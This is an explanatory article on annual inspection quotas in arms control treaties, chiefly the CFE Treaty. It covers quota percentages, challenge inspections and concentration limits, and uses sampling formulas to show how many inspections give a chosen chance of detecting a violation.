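# Annual inspection quotas in arms control treaties and their design

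## What inspection quotas limit and why states want them

An inspection quota in an arms control treaty fixes how many on-site inspections a state must accept, or may carry out, in a given period, usually a year. In these inspections, foreign or international inspectors visit a state to check its declaration of weapons or facilities, or to search for a violation.

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's forces from outside, with satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. According to Woolf's report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), this changed in the late 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, was the first to open US and Soviet territory to extensive inspections. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE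 Treaty) followed in 1990, covering tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991, covering long-range nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report by Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), notes that New START, signed in 2010, has expired without a replacement.

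The design of quotas now matters for artificial intelligence too, because several proposed agreements would limit or monitor the computing power used to train AI models, and inspectors could visit the data centers that house it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which states would accept continuous on-site verification of how they use their AI chips. No such treaty is in force. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

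### From declaration to inspection

Before any inspection, each state declares how many weapons of each type it holds and where they are. It then updates the figures at regular intervals and notifies the other parties of changes in between. Under START I, for instance, a state had to give at least 24 hours' notice before a mobile missile launcher left its base area for another location. The other side compares this information with its own satellite images before sending inspectors. Mayhew and colleagues call the exchange of data the foundation of the system and describe the data as "selectively verified", meaning that inspectors check enough of it to have an acceptable probability of finding an inaccuracy.

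The CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* sets out the steps of a visit. The inspectors arrived at an agreed point of entry and, between one and 16 hours later, named the site they wanted to see. The host state then had nine hours to get them there, or 15 in difficult terrain. On arrival the team received a diagram of the site and had half an hour to choose which regiment, storage site or other unit to inspect. The hosts briefed the team on how many tanks, guns and aircraft were present and explained any difference from the latest declaration. The inspectors could then look for themselves for up to 48 hours at one site.

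Inspectors cannot count an army or a missile force in a few such visits a year, and the negotiators did not expect them to. Woolf stresses that START I's inspections confirmed figures the parties already had from satellites and data exchanges, rather than providing an independent source of information. Their deterrent value came from surprise. A state that kept extra warheads on its missiles did not know which missile the inspectors would pick, and the short notice made it extremely difficult to remove the surplus and hide the evidence. It could instead have kept extra missiles at a secret site, but planners thought this costlier and riskier, since a single sighting of a missile outside the declared sites would have raised the question of a violation.

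Sampling therefore puts the whole declaration at risk of a check while inspectors check only a small part of it, but it also leaves gaps. If a hypothetical state declares 40 sites, one of them falsely, and inspectors visit six different sites at random each year, they have a 15 percent chance of visiting the falsely declared site in a given year. Governments have accepted such gaps because they did not aim to catch every violation. Woolf recounts that in the 1970s US officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations, although its officials defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in much the same terms.

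### Which inspections count against a quota

Baseline inspections check the first declarations soon after a treaty takes effect. START I allowed one at each declared facility, between 45 and 165 days after the treaty's entry into force. It needed no annual quota for them, because the list of facilities already fixed the total. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, capped inspections in its opening months. New START had no baseline inspections, since the parties could start from the data they had gathered under START I.

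Quotas chiefly limit routine short-notice inspections. These inspections take place at declared sites throughout the treaty's life, and the inspecting state can request one without suspecting a violation. START I had separate annual quotas for different routine tasks, such as counting the warheads on a missile or revisiting a facility that the host had removed from the list of declared sites.

When a state destroys or converts weapons to get below a limit, the other side may send inspectors to confirm it. These elimination inspections usually fall outside the quota. Under the CFE Treaty, the host could not refuse them, and they did not count toward its annual quota. The host has little reason to want a ceiling on them, because it decides how much to destroy and when, and it wants the other side to accept that the weapons are gone. Under New START, however, some checks on eliminated missiles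 counted toward the annual total.

Treaties differ most in how they handle challenge inspections, which go to undeclared places or follow from a suspicion. A CFE challenge inspection could cover an area of up to 65 square kilometres. It counted against both a small quota of its own and the host's quota of routine inspections, so it meant one fewer visit to a declared site. The host could refuse, but it then had to provide "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty, and the refused inspection did not count. START I was narrower. The parties listed a small number of "suspect sites" in advance, and inspections there shared a quota with routine checks of data.

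Most of this variety follows a rule of thumb that quotas apply to visits an inspecting state can demand at any time, but usually not to visits the host triggers by its own actions. START I set no quota for inspections of new facilities or for inspections after a host sent its mobile missiles out on exercise. A host that wanted fewer of these inspections could open fewer facilities or hold fewer exercises.

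### Passive and active quotas

A state's passive quota is the number of inspections it must accept in a set period, and its active quota is the number it may carry out. The *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), under which states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, defines the passive quota as the number of flights that a state "is obliged to accept" and the active quota as the number it "has the right to conduct".

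The distinction between passive quotas (inspections a state must accept) and active quotas (inspections it may carry out) hardly matters between two states, since every inspection one must accept is one the other may carry out, but it matters a great deal with a dozen or more parties. If a state with 40 sites must accept six inspections and has nine neighbours, somebody has to decide which neighbours get them. Under the CFE Treaty, no state had to accept more than half of its annual quota for declared sites from the same inspecting state, so a single neighbour could insist on three at most. The Open Skies Treaty has a similar cap. It also bars a state's total active quota from exceeding its total passive quota, so a government that wants to fly more over others must agree to accept at least as many flights over its own territory.

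### Annual quota, frequency rule and continuous presence

A quota is one way to set how much inspection a state must accept. A treaty can instead use a frequency rule, which sets how often inspectors visit each facility or how much effort they spend there, so the total depends on the number of facilities. Or it can station inspectors at a site all year. The table applies the three rules to the state with 40 sites, assuming each visit lasts two days.

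| Rule | What the treaty fixes | What the state must accept in a year | After it opens ten more sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual quota | Six inspections, at sites the inspectors choose | 6 visits, or 12 days of inspection | 6 visits, 12 days |
| Frequency rule | One inspection of every site every two years | 20 visits, or 40 days | 25 visits, 50 days |
| Continuous presence | Inspectors at every site all year | 40 resident teams, or 14,600 days | 50 resident teams, 18,250 days |

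Under an annual quota of six visits, a state with 40 sites knows in advance how many days of inspection it may have to host. At least 34 sites will not be inspected that year, but the state does not know which ones, so it has to keep all 40 in compliance. A fixed quota's weakness is that it covers a smaller share of sites as the state adds more. Six visits can cover 15 percent of 40 sites but only 12 percent of 50.

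Negotiators can correct this by writing the quota as a percentage of sites, as those of the CFE Treaty did. The treaty's long-run rate of 15 percent would also give our state six inspections, and the number would grow with the number of sites. But a percentage quota still fixes only the total and lets inspectors choose which sites to visit, whereas a frequency rule guarantees that each site is inspected.

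That guarantee is the main attraction of a frequency rule, which suits cases where a violation at any one facility would be serious. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, bases its inspection frequencies partly on timeliness goals, the longest time it allows between a violation and its detection. However, only the number of its facilities limits the host's burden, and a fixed interval is predictable. After inspectors leave a site, its managers can guess that they have some time before the next visit, unless the rule also allows an early return.

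Continuous presence leaves no such interval, but its cost makes it impractical for most sites. The INF Treaty confined it to one missile assembly plant in each country, and START I extended it to the plants that assembled mobile missiles. Each plant was fenced, and every vehicle big enough to carry the first stage of a missile had to leave through one gate, where inspectors had scales and other measuring equipment. Because every new missile had to pass through that gate, a team at one plant could count additions to a force spread over many bases. The work was also slow, and Woolf quotes a US inspector on the Russian plant at Votkinsk as saying, "We could have months go by without inspecting a missile." New START did not include continuous presence.

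### Why the host wants a ceiling and the inspector a floor

Each side has its own reasons for wanting a fixed number of inspections. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the compromises in past treaties to two trade-offs, both of which help explain quotas.

Better verification needs more detailed access, which exposes things that a state has good reason to hide. For example, the VCDNP report notes that inspectors need exact, current data on where missiles are, but the same data would help an enemy target them. Participants in START I inspections reported learning useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures that had no direct bearing on the treaty's limits. The same concern arose in early 1963 during talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains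 that this small gap mattered because seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections offered opportunities for espionage as well as assurance.

States have protections against spying besides quotas. Under START I, the host could shield the front end of a missile while inspectors checked its warheads, and under the CFE Treaty it could declare a building or a piece of equipment a "sensitive point" and limit or refuse access to it. These measures restrict what inspectors see on a visit. A quota, which limits the number of visits, is a cruder protection, but it is useful where nobody can be sure what a trained observer will notice.

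The other trade-off is that more data and more frequent inspections give a fuller picture but cost more money and disrupt work at the site. Mayhew and colleagues think the disruption is worst for civilian facilities, and they link this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which generally limits regular inspections of a facility to three in ten years. They also name cost as the main reason why the United States and Russia let START I lapse in 2009 and negotiated New START, which had a lighter regime of 18 inspections a year. The timing of visits also matters. Under the CFE Treaty, most states had to receive only two inspection teams at once, so that the others could not send all their teams in the same week.

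A quota also serves the inspecting state, which wants a right to inspect that does not depend on the host's goodwill. The CFE Treaty gave it that right for declared sites. The host could not refuse an inspection within the quota, and could delay it only in an emergency beyond its control or when too many teams were already in the country. The inspecting state did not have to produce evidence or accuse anyone. A government that had to allege cheating before every visit would make few visits and cause many quarrels. Because percentages alone would have exempted some small armies, the treaty also required every state to accept at least one inspection a year of its declared units, however few units it had.

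A passive quota thus limits how many inspections the host must accept and guarantees inspectors the right to conduct that many, though they may use fewer. Setting the quota is partly a technical matter, but Mayhew and colleagues argue that the standard behind it is political. Each state decides what counts as a "significant" violation and what probability of detection is "acceptable", and the parties then settle their differences in negotiation. The standard also changes as arsenals shrink. Missing ten percent of 4,000 warheads is much less serious than missing ten percent of 100, and if states had promised to eliminate all of them, even one or two hidden warheads might matter.

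## Quotas set as a share of military units under the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty set each state's passive quota as a percentage of its military units. Its 22 original parties, all members of NATO or the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, agreed to limit their tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists about 3,400 units and facilities that the parties reported as holding such equipment in February 1991, 910 of them Soviet. The negotiators agreed to base quotas on this count after a dispute in 1990, in which NATO had wanted a formula based on territory and weapons instead.

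### What counts as a unit

The treaty's counting unit was the object of verification. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, this was normally a brigade or regiment, or its air force equivalent, that held equipment limited by the treaty. A battalion counted separately if it was independent or had its own location. Storage sites, repair units, training schools and airfields also counted, but thresholds excluded minor ones. For instance, an airfield counted only if at least six combat aircraft or helicopters regularly flew from it, and a training school only if it used at least 30 items of limited equipment, or more than 12 of one kind.

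The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, a commentary by US officials available from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that naval infantry units were not objects of verification and so did not count toward the quota, even though their tanks counted toward the treaty's limits. Inspectors could visit these units only by requesting a challenge inspection. Sites where states destroyed surplus weapons were objects of verification, but states excluded them when calculating the quota because inspections there did not use any of it.

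Several objects often shared one base, which the treaty called a declared site. Suppose a base houses a tank regiment, an artillery regiment and an independent repair unit. Because the negotiators counted units rather than sites, the base counted three times instead of once, and inspectors could visit it three times to see everything. Each inspection covered one of the three units. The team could go anywhere on the base, including shared ground such as firing ranges and railway ramps, except areas that belonged exclusively to the other two units. If some of the chosen regiment's tanks stood in another unit's area, the escorts had to show them during the same visit. But according to a Soviet explanation from autumn 1990, which Koulik and Kokoski quote, "you have to use another inspection to look at another regiment". The team could begin that second inspection within three hours.

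Because the treaty counted units, the number of inspections depended on the size and structure of a state's forces, not on how it housed them. If the treaty had counted sites instead, a state that moved ten regiments from ten small bases to one large one would have cut its quota by 90 percent without giving up any tanks.

The value of each inspection still depended on where the host drew the boundary of the site. In August 1992, a month after the treaty took effect, Russia and some other eastern states sent out new data that made each unit on a shared base a separate declared site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*, a chapter from an official US history of the inspections, reports that the quota stayed the same because the number of units had not fallen, but inspectors lost access to the common areas. Inspectors also had to reveal which unit they would inspect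 when they named the site at the point of entry, since each site now contained only one unit. This gave the host more than six hours to prepare instead of about one. In one place, the boundary between two declared sites ran through the middle of a dormitory.

Lynn Hansen, the US ambassador to the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed disputes, complained that a host could now move equipment across a road and hide it in a neighbouring unit's area while the team was travelling. NATO inspectors kept returning to the bases and recording the disagreement in their reports. Russia corrected the boundaries in its annual data exchange that December, but Belarus and Ukraine did not correct theirs.

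### How a state could change its own total

The treaty gave states some choice over how to count a regiment whose battalions were based in different places. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, a state could treat battalions as part of their regiment if they were no more than 15 kilometres from each other or from the regiment's headquarters. For example, if a regiment kept some of its tanks at headquarters and the rest with three battalions, each ten kilometres away, the state could report either four objects or one. An army of 100 such regiments could therefore report either 400 objects or 100. At 15 percent a year, it would have to accept 60 inspections in the first case and 15 in the second.

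Merging battalions helped the host less than these figures suggest. A team that chose a merged regiment could, in one inspection, visit every place where the regiment permanently kept equipment. But it had the same 48 hours for four locations as for one, so it would probably have looked at each less thoroughly.

The total also depended on where a state kept its weapons. Each state reported its objects of verification every 15 December, and that report determined its quota for the next year. A unit that no longer held any limited equipment no longer counted. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved large amounts of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Much of it came from specialised support units, which were left with no limited equipment. According to the US history published by the Federation of American Scientists, this cut the number of Soviet objects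 from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. In the treaty's opening months, when the quota was 20 percent, the Soviet Union therefore had to accept fewer than 200 inspections instead of about 300.

### Four periods, four percentages

The percentage changed over the treaty's life. The table applies it to the 910 objects the Soviet Union reported in February 1991, rounding fractions down and assuming this number stays the same. The last column shows how many of the inspections could be challenge inspections.

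| Period | Passive quota | Inspections for 910 objects | Of these, challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days (baseline validation) | 20% of objects | 182 | Up to 27 |
| Next three years (reduction) | 10% a year | 91 a year | Up to 13 a year |
| Next 120 days (residual level validation) | 20% | 182 | Up to 27 |
| Rest of the treaty's life (residual period) | 15% a year | 136 a year | Up to 31 a year |

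These figures are only an illustration. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect in July 1992, and its successor states had their own quotas.

The opening rate was high because inspectors had to check declarations on the ground for the first time. The 182 visits in 120 days come to about three every two days. In the reduction period the rate fell to one visit every four days, as states began to destroy or convert their surplus weapons. US officials explain in their commentary that the quota could be lower in those years because inspectors could also watch the reductions, which had no quota and which the host could not refuse to let them see.

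At least 15 days before it began reducing a batch of weapons, a state had to announce the place and dates. Inspectors could stay at the site throughout, copy the factory serial number of each tank or gun before it was destroyed, and check the numbers again at the end. The protocol made one exception to unlimited access. A state that converted military vehicles to civilian use had to accept no more than ten inspections a year to confirm that it had finished the conversions.

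After the reductions ended, the quota rose to 20 percent again for 120 days so that inspectors could check whether each state had come down to its limits. It then settled at 15 percent a year. By the end of the second 120-day period, just over three and a half years after the treaty took effect, inspectors could have made 637 visits to the Soviet forces in this example. Those visits would have covered 70 percent of the objects if inspectors had never visited the same one twice and had made no challenge inspections.

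The protocol does not specify how to round fractional quotas. Fifteen percent of 910, for example, is 136.5, which could mean 136 inspections or 137. US officials leaned toward rounding down, because the protocol required a state to accept a number of inspections "not to exceed" its quota, and 137 exceeds 136.5. Rounding makes a significant difference only for small armies. Canada reported 13 objects in February 1991, and 15 percent of 13 is 1.95, so rounding down would have required it to accept one inspection instead of two.

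### Challenge inspections inside the quota

Each state with territory in the treaty area also had a quota of challenge inspections, which could cover areas it had not declared. In the first three periods this quota was 15 percent of the number of declared-site inspections due on the state's territory, and in the last period it was 23 percent. Challenge inspections counted toward the main quota, so the Soviet Union in our example would still have had to receive only 136 inspections in a year of the final period. If five of them had been challenge inspections, 131 would have remained for declared sites.

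The challenge quota was a percentage of another quota that was itself a percentage of objects, so it came to only 3 percent of all objects in the first 120 days and about 3.5 percent a year in the final period. The United States and Canada had no such quota, because challenge inspections covered an area of land and neither country had territory in the treaty area.

The host's right to refuse challenge inspections helps to explain why these inspections shared a quota with visits to declared sites. If the negotiators had reserved 31 inspections a year for challenges alone, a host could have refused all of them and faced only 105 visits. Under the actual rules, refusing did not reduce the number of inspections a host had to accept. The host had two hours to answer a request, and if it refused, the team kept its quota and could immediately name another area or a declared site. US officials described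 the challenge quota as the most that a state could be expected to accept, and thought that a state that consistently refused could be said to be acting in "bad faith".

US inspectors made little use of challenge inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*, another chapter of the official history, records 44 US inspections in the first 120 days, of which only one, in Belarus, was a challenge inspection. One reason may be that each challenge inspection meant one fewer visit to a declared unit, when inspectors had many declarations to check.

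An inspection of a declared regiment counted against the quota of the state that owned the regiment, even if it was based abroad, while a challenge inspection counted against the quota of the state whose land the team searched, regardless of who owned the equipment there. Inspections by allies counted like any others. Visits to sites where states kept decommissioned weapons did not count, because these sites were declared but were not objects of verification. If events beyond the inspecting state's control prevented its team from reaching the first site on time, the state could cancel the inspection without it counting.

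### Limits on concentration

The percentages fixed how many inspections a state received, and further rules limited how many of those inspections other states could direct at one place or one army. One rule barred any state from using more than half of another's quota in a calendar year. US officials expected it to restrain mainly the Soviet Union, which might otherwise have sent most of its teams to a single NATO country. The quota periods, however, did not match calendar years, and the officials suggested that the Joint Consultative Group might have to resolve this mismatch.

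A state had to accept two inspection teams at a time, or 2 percent of the number of inspections due in that period if that was higher. The higher figure applied only to states facing more than 100 inspections, which in practice meant the Soviet Union and possibly Germany. Without it, two teams at a time, each staying the full 48 hours, could complete only 120 of the Soviet Union's 182 inspections in 120 days. Two percent of 182 is 3.64, which US officials thought should be rounded up to four because the rule called for the greater number. Four teams at a time could complete 240 inspections in the same 120 days. However, no more than two teams could work at once in any one Soviet military district, and only one at any inspection site.

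A team could visit several sites on one trip. It had 48 hours in the country for the first inspection and 36 more for each later one, up to a total of ten days. This formula stopped inspectors from spending long periods in a country without inspecting anything. Longer trips also saved the inspecting state money, because it paid for travel to and from the host country while the host paid for transport and lodging inside it. During the first 120 days, Russian inspectors visited ten US sites in just two trips. US teams visited only one or two sites per trip, partly because NATO had given each of its members three-day slots.

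Forces stationed abroad needed separate rules. In February 1991 all 169 US objects in Europe were on other countries' territory, and many Soviet units were still based in eastern Germany. A state's quota covered all its objects in the treaty area, at home or abroad, but the treaty also limited the number of inspections on any one territory. In their commentary, US officials gave the example of a Soviet Union with 500 objects, 400 of them at home. In the first 120 days it would have had to accept 100 inspections (20 percent of 500), but no more than 80 on its own soil (20 percent of 400). Inspectors could have used the other 20 only on Soviet units elsewhere.

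The worked example of 910 objects leaves out this complication. Those objects include Soviet units stationed abroad, so some of the 182 opening inspections would have taken place outside the Soviet Union. The number of challenge inspections would also have differed slightly, because it depended on the inspections due on a state's territory rather than the inspections due for its forces.

The treaty also capped declared-site inspections of foreign troops at their share of the objects in the host country. If a quarter of the objects in Germany belonged to the United States, no more than a quarter of the declared-site inspections there could go to US units. Without this rule, the Soviet Union could have used every inspection in Germany on US units.

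The minimum of one declared-site inspection a year set the quota for very small armies. Luxembourg, for example, had two objects, and 15 percent of two is only 0.3. Every state with territory in the treaty area also had a minimum quota of one challenge inspection a year. This applied even to Iceland, which had no objects and therefore no declared sites to inspect. US officials concluded that a state acting in good faith had to accept at least one challenge inspection a year, despite the right of refusal.

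### The 1999 revision and the end of the treaty

By 1999 the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and some of its former members had joined NATO, so a treaty between two blocs made little sense. The parties, by then 30, signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999). The first three periods were over, and the agreement would have simplified and raised the quotas by replacing the 15 percent annual rate then in force with a single rate of 20 percent. A state with 910 objects would have had to accept 182 inspections a year, up from 136. Challenge inspections would still have been limited to 23 percent of the total, so their maximum number would have risen from 31 to 42.

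Under the revision, states would also have rounded fractions to the nearest whole number. The cap of half a quota for any one inspecting state would have applied to the same treaty year as the quota. No state, however large, would have had to receive more than two teams at once. That was now enough, because two teams at a time could complete 365 inspections of 48 hours each in a year. Hosts would have paid for 75 percent of the quota and inspecting states for the remaining 25 percent.

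One new provision would have added inspections in the regions that worried other states most, which a national percentage alone does not do. Russia would have accepted up to ten extra inspections a year in specified regions, mainly its Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts, and Ukraine one in the Odessa region. The inspecting states would have paid for them. The extra inspections in these regions could not outnumber the ordinary ones there in the same year, so inspectors would also have had to use part of the normal quota there.

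The revised treaty never took effect. Russia suspended participation in the original treaty in 2007, citing the US presence in eastern Europe and NATO's refusal to ratify the revision, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The quota rules gave other states a right to inspect but no way to enforce it. The quota was also a share of the units the host reported each December, so when a state stops reporting, there is no current total from which to calculate it.

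Russian diplomats kept attending the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015. *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* (Felgenhauer, 2015) reports that Russia's arms control representative in Vienna then declared the withdrawal announced in 2007 "now complete". Russia formally withdrew only in 2023. In response, NATO called it "unsustainable" for its members to abide by the treaty while Russia did not, and announced that they intended to suspend it. Almost all the remaining parties have since done so.

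## Calculating how many inspections are enough

A state could work out how many visits to expect from the CFE Treaty's long-run quota of 15 percent, but not how likely those visits were to find a violation. That likelihood is called the detection probability. When inspectors choose sites at random, it depends on how many sites the state has declared, how many of them are in violation and how many the inspectors visit.

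### The sampling formula

Suppose a state declares 100 sites, hides surplus tanks at five of them and must accept 15 inspections a year. Assume for now that a team always finds the surplus if it visits one of those five sites.

Suppose inspectors pick 15 of 100 sites at random, and five of the 100 are in violation. The first site they pick has a 95 in 100 chance of being clean. If it is, 94 of the remaining 99 sites are clean, so the second has a 94 in 99 chance, and so on down to 81 in 86 for the fifteenth. Multiplying the 15 fractions gives 0.436, so the inspectors have a 44 percent chance of missing all five violating sites and a 56 percent chance of finding at least one.

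For N sites, of which d are in violation and n receive an inspection, the general formula is:

Detection probability = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only clean sites.

A violation that lasts for years gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they draw 15 sites from the full list each year and the same five stay in violation, the chance of missing all five for three years running is 0.436 cubed, or 8 percent, so the detection probability rises to 92 percent. It would be 95 percent if the inspectors never returned to a site, because they would see 45 different ones. But the host would soon notice that inspected sites were not visited again and could move its surplus there, so drawing from the full list each year is usually the better policy.

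### Why the same percentage gives less assurance in a small state

A state with 20 sites, one of them in violation, has the same 15 percent quota (three inspections a year) and the same 5 percent share of sites in violation. But the probability of detecting the violation is only 15 percent in one year and 39 percent over three. If inspectors drew a new random sample each year, they would need 15 years to reach 90 percent.

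The table adds a much larger state and shows how many inspections in a single year would give a 90 percent chance of detection.

| Declared sites | Sites in violation (5%) | Inspections at a 15% quota | Detection probability in one year | Inspections needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 15% | 18 (90% of sites) |
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 56% | 37 (37% of sites) |
| 1,000 | 50 | 150 | Over 99.9% | 44 (4.4% of sites) |

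The difference comes from the number of violating sites. With a 15 percent quota, inspectors have an 85 percent chance of missing any particular site. The chance that they miss all five of five violating sites is roughly 0.85 to the fifth power, or 44 percent, and they almost never miss all 50 of 50. When only one site is in violation, the detection probability equals the percentage of sites visited, whether the state has 20 sites or 1,000. A percentage quota is therefore much more likely to detect widespread cheating than a violation at a single site.

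Neighbouring states might accept a 15 percent chance of finding one surplus regiment in a small army, but they would probably not accept the same chance of finding a hidden nuclear warhead.

As the total number of sites grows, the number of inspections needed soon levels off if the share of sites in violation stays the same. *Statistical Table NRP* (2020), a sampling guide from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, gives 45 samples for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one violation when the violation rate is 5 percent, and 59 samples for a 95 percent chance. These figures hold for any large population, so a state with 10,000 sites would need hardly more inspections than one with 1,000.

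### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors can visit the right site and still miss the violation. If p is the chance that a team finds a violation where there is one, a visit to one violating site fails with probability 1 − p, and visits to k such sites all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The overall chance of failure is the sum, over every possible k, of (1 − p)^k times the chance that the sample contains exactly k violating sites.

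If p is 80 percent, the detection probability in the 100-site state falls from 56 to 48 percent, and inspectors need 46 inspections instead of 37 for a 90 percent chance of detection. In the 20-site state, three inspections give only a 12 percent chance of detection. Even if inspectors visited all 20 sites, they would have an 80 percent chance of finding the violation, so no quota could reach the 90 percent target in a single round.

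Kim and Ham (2018), in *Exploring Possibilities*, applied this method to North Korea for the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank. They assumed that the Yongbyon nuclear complex had about 400 buildings and that five of them hid nuclear material. With p at 90 percent, inspectors would have to visit 164 buildings for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the five hiding places were instead among 14,000 underground facilities, inspectors would have to visit 5,735. Both figures are about 41 percent of the total because the number of violating sites is five in both cases. The share needed rises to about 45 percent when p is 80 percent and to more than half when p is 70 percent.

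False alarms are a reason to keep quotas smaller. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Attributes Sampling*, distinguish two kinds of check. In attributes sampling, inspectors can clearly see whether a declaration is false, as when a shed holds 12 tanks instead of ten, so there are no false alarms. In variables sampling, inspectors measure something and allow for error, so they sometimes suspect a compliant state. If each visit had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a compliant state would face a 14 percent chance of at least one in 15 visits, and a 78 percent chance in 150. Avenhaus and Canty consider certifying legal behaviour as important as detecting illegal behaviour, and a large quota with unreliable measurements would often fail to certify a compliant state.

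### The judgements that come before the arithmetic

Governments must decide what they want to detect, and how reliably, before they can use the formula to calculate a number. Strait and Sicherman (2008), in *Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, listed the decisions NATO had to make before choosing a quota for the treaty's opening months. They wrote the analysis before the treaty was concluded (2008 is the date of the online record), to support recommendations on how many inspections each country should be allowed.

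NATO had to decide what chance it wanted of detecting a violation and what chance it would accept of falsely accusing the Warsaw Pact. It then had to decide how much extra intrusion better verification was worth. In the 100-site state with five violating sites, 13 inspections give a 50 percent chance of detection, 37 give 90 percent, 45 give 95 percent and 59 give 99 percent. Going from 95 to 99 percent therefore takes 14 more inspections, one more than it takes to reach 50 percent. Since NATO states would have to accept inspections too, they had reason to stop well short of certainty.

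Strait and Sicherman also asked how large a force would make a violation militarily significant. This can affect the number of inspections needed more than the choice of detection probability does. If the smallest significant violation would fill ten of the 100 sites, 20 inspections give a 90 percent chance of finding some of it. If it would fit at one site, the same chance requires 90 inspections.

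Each NATO member still had to decide how far to coordinate with its allies and rely on their inspections. The treaty let any one country carry out at most half of a quota, so a single ally could make no more than seven of the 15 visits to the 100-site state. Its chance of detection was 31 percent from its own inspections alone and 56 percent if it also trusted its allies' findings. US teams spread their baseline inspections over nine countries, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists, so the United States needed its allies' findings to judge most of those armies.

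### Searching for violations from the air

A state can also hide weapons away from its declared sites, where there is no list to sample from. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report for the US Congress, estimated how many observation flights it would take to find illegal missiles in the Soviet Union. The missiles were mobile, so inspectors could not rule out areas they had already photographed. Each flight had the same chance of success, q, and the probability of detection after n flights was 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

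The first case was the SS-24, a missile carried on trains. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) estimated that one flight would have a 4 percent chance of seeing any particular missile train. It put the chance of finding a violation at only 2 percent per flight, because some trains would not be out on the network, the rest would be hard to tell from ordinary trains, and analysts would hesitate to accuse the other side. Fifty flights a year would have a 63 percent chance of finding a violation, even if they looked for nothing else.

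Road-mobile missiles were harder to find. OTA assumed that the Soviet Union had hidden 50 launchers for the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, in an area of five million square miles. Each flight had a 1 percent chance of seeing at least one launcher, so 229 flights would give a 90 percent chance of seeing one, and 298 would give a 95 percent chance. At OTA's estimate of $50,000 per flight, 229 flights would cost about $11.5 million.

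These figures assume that all 50 launchers are in place from the start. If the Soviet Union had instead deployed one a week and inspectors had flown once a week, only about half the launchers would have been in place on an average flight. OTA estimated a 22 percent chance of finding at least one before deployment was complete.

Detecting a faster violation takes even more inspections. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000) examines 154 Russian SS-18 missiles that were due to lose their warheads under START II, a treaty that never took effect. It assumes that Russia could secretly put the warheads back on eight missiles a day. Ten inspections a year would have had a slightly under 25 percent chance of discovering this before Russia re-armed all 154, although the next inspection would have been sure to find it. Inspectors would have needed about 2,000 visits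 a year for a 90 percent chance of discovering it before Russia re-armed 30 missiles, which would take less than four days. Satellites would have needed about 9,000 images for the same chance, because they cannot see into a closed silo and would have to photograph the work in progress.

A 90 percent detection probability also does not mean that a clean record makes compliance 90 percent certain. OTA gave the example of an analyst who initially sees a 25 percent chance that the Soviet Union has no illegal launchers, a 70 percent chance that it has five and a 5 percent chance that it has 50. After 229 flights without a sighting, the analyst should lower the chance of 50 launchers to about 1 percent, but the chance of five only to 69 percent, because that many flights would usually miss so small a force.

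OTA also tried choosing the number of flights by their value instead of by a target probability. It set the harm from an undetected missile at $500 million and the cost of countering a detected one at $200 million. Using the analyst's initial probabilities, it found that 200 flights, costing $10 million in all, would reduce the expected cost of violations from $3 billion to $2.17 billion, including the cost of the flights. To use this method, governments must estimate what a violation would cost them. OTA's figures are guesses, and it acknowledged that other reasonable assumptions could make the flights a poor investment.

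### What the host and the inspectors can do to change the odds

OTA warned against trusting arms inspections the way people trust opinion polls. A poll can estimate a whole country's views from 1,600 people, but pollsters face no opponent trying to distort the sample. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) had already built a mathematical model around the possibility that a state would tamper with what inspectors sampled.

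If inspectors choose sites at random, the host can't lower its chance of being caught by choosing where to cheat, but it can by cheating at fewer sites. In our 100-site example, a state that could fit the surplus from five sites into one would cut the detection probability from 56 to 15 percent. The drawback, as Kim and Ham point out for North Korea's warheads, is that one successful inspection would then expose everything the state had hidden.

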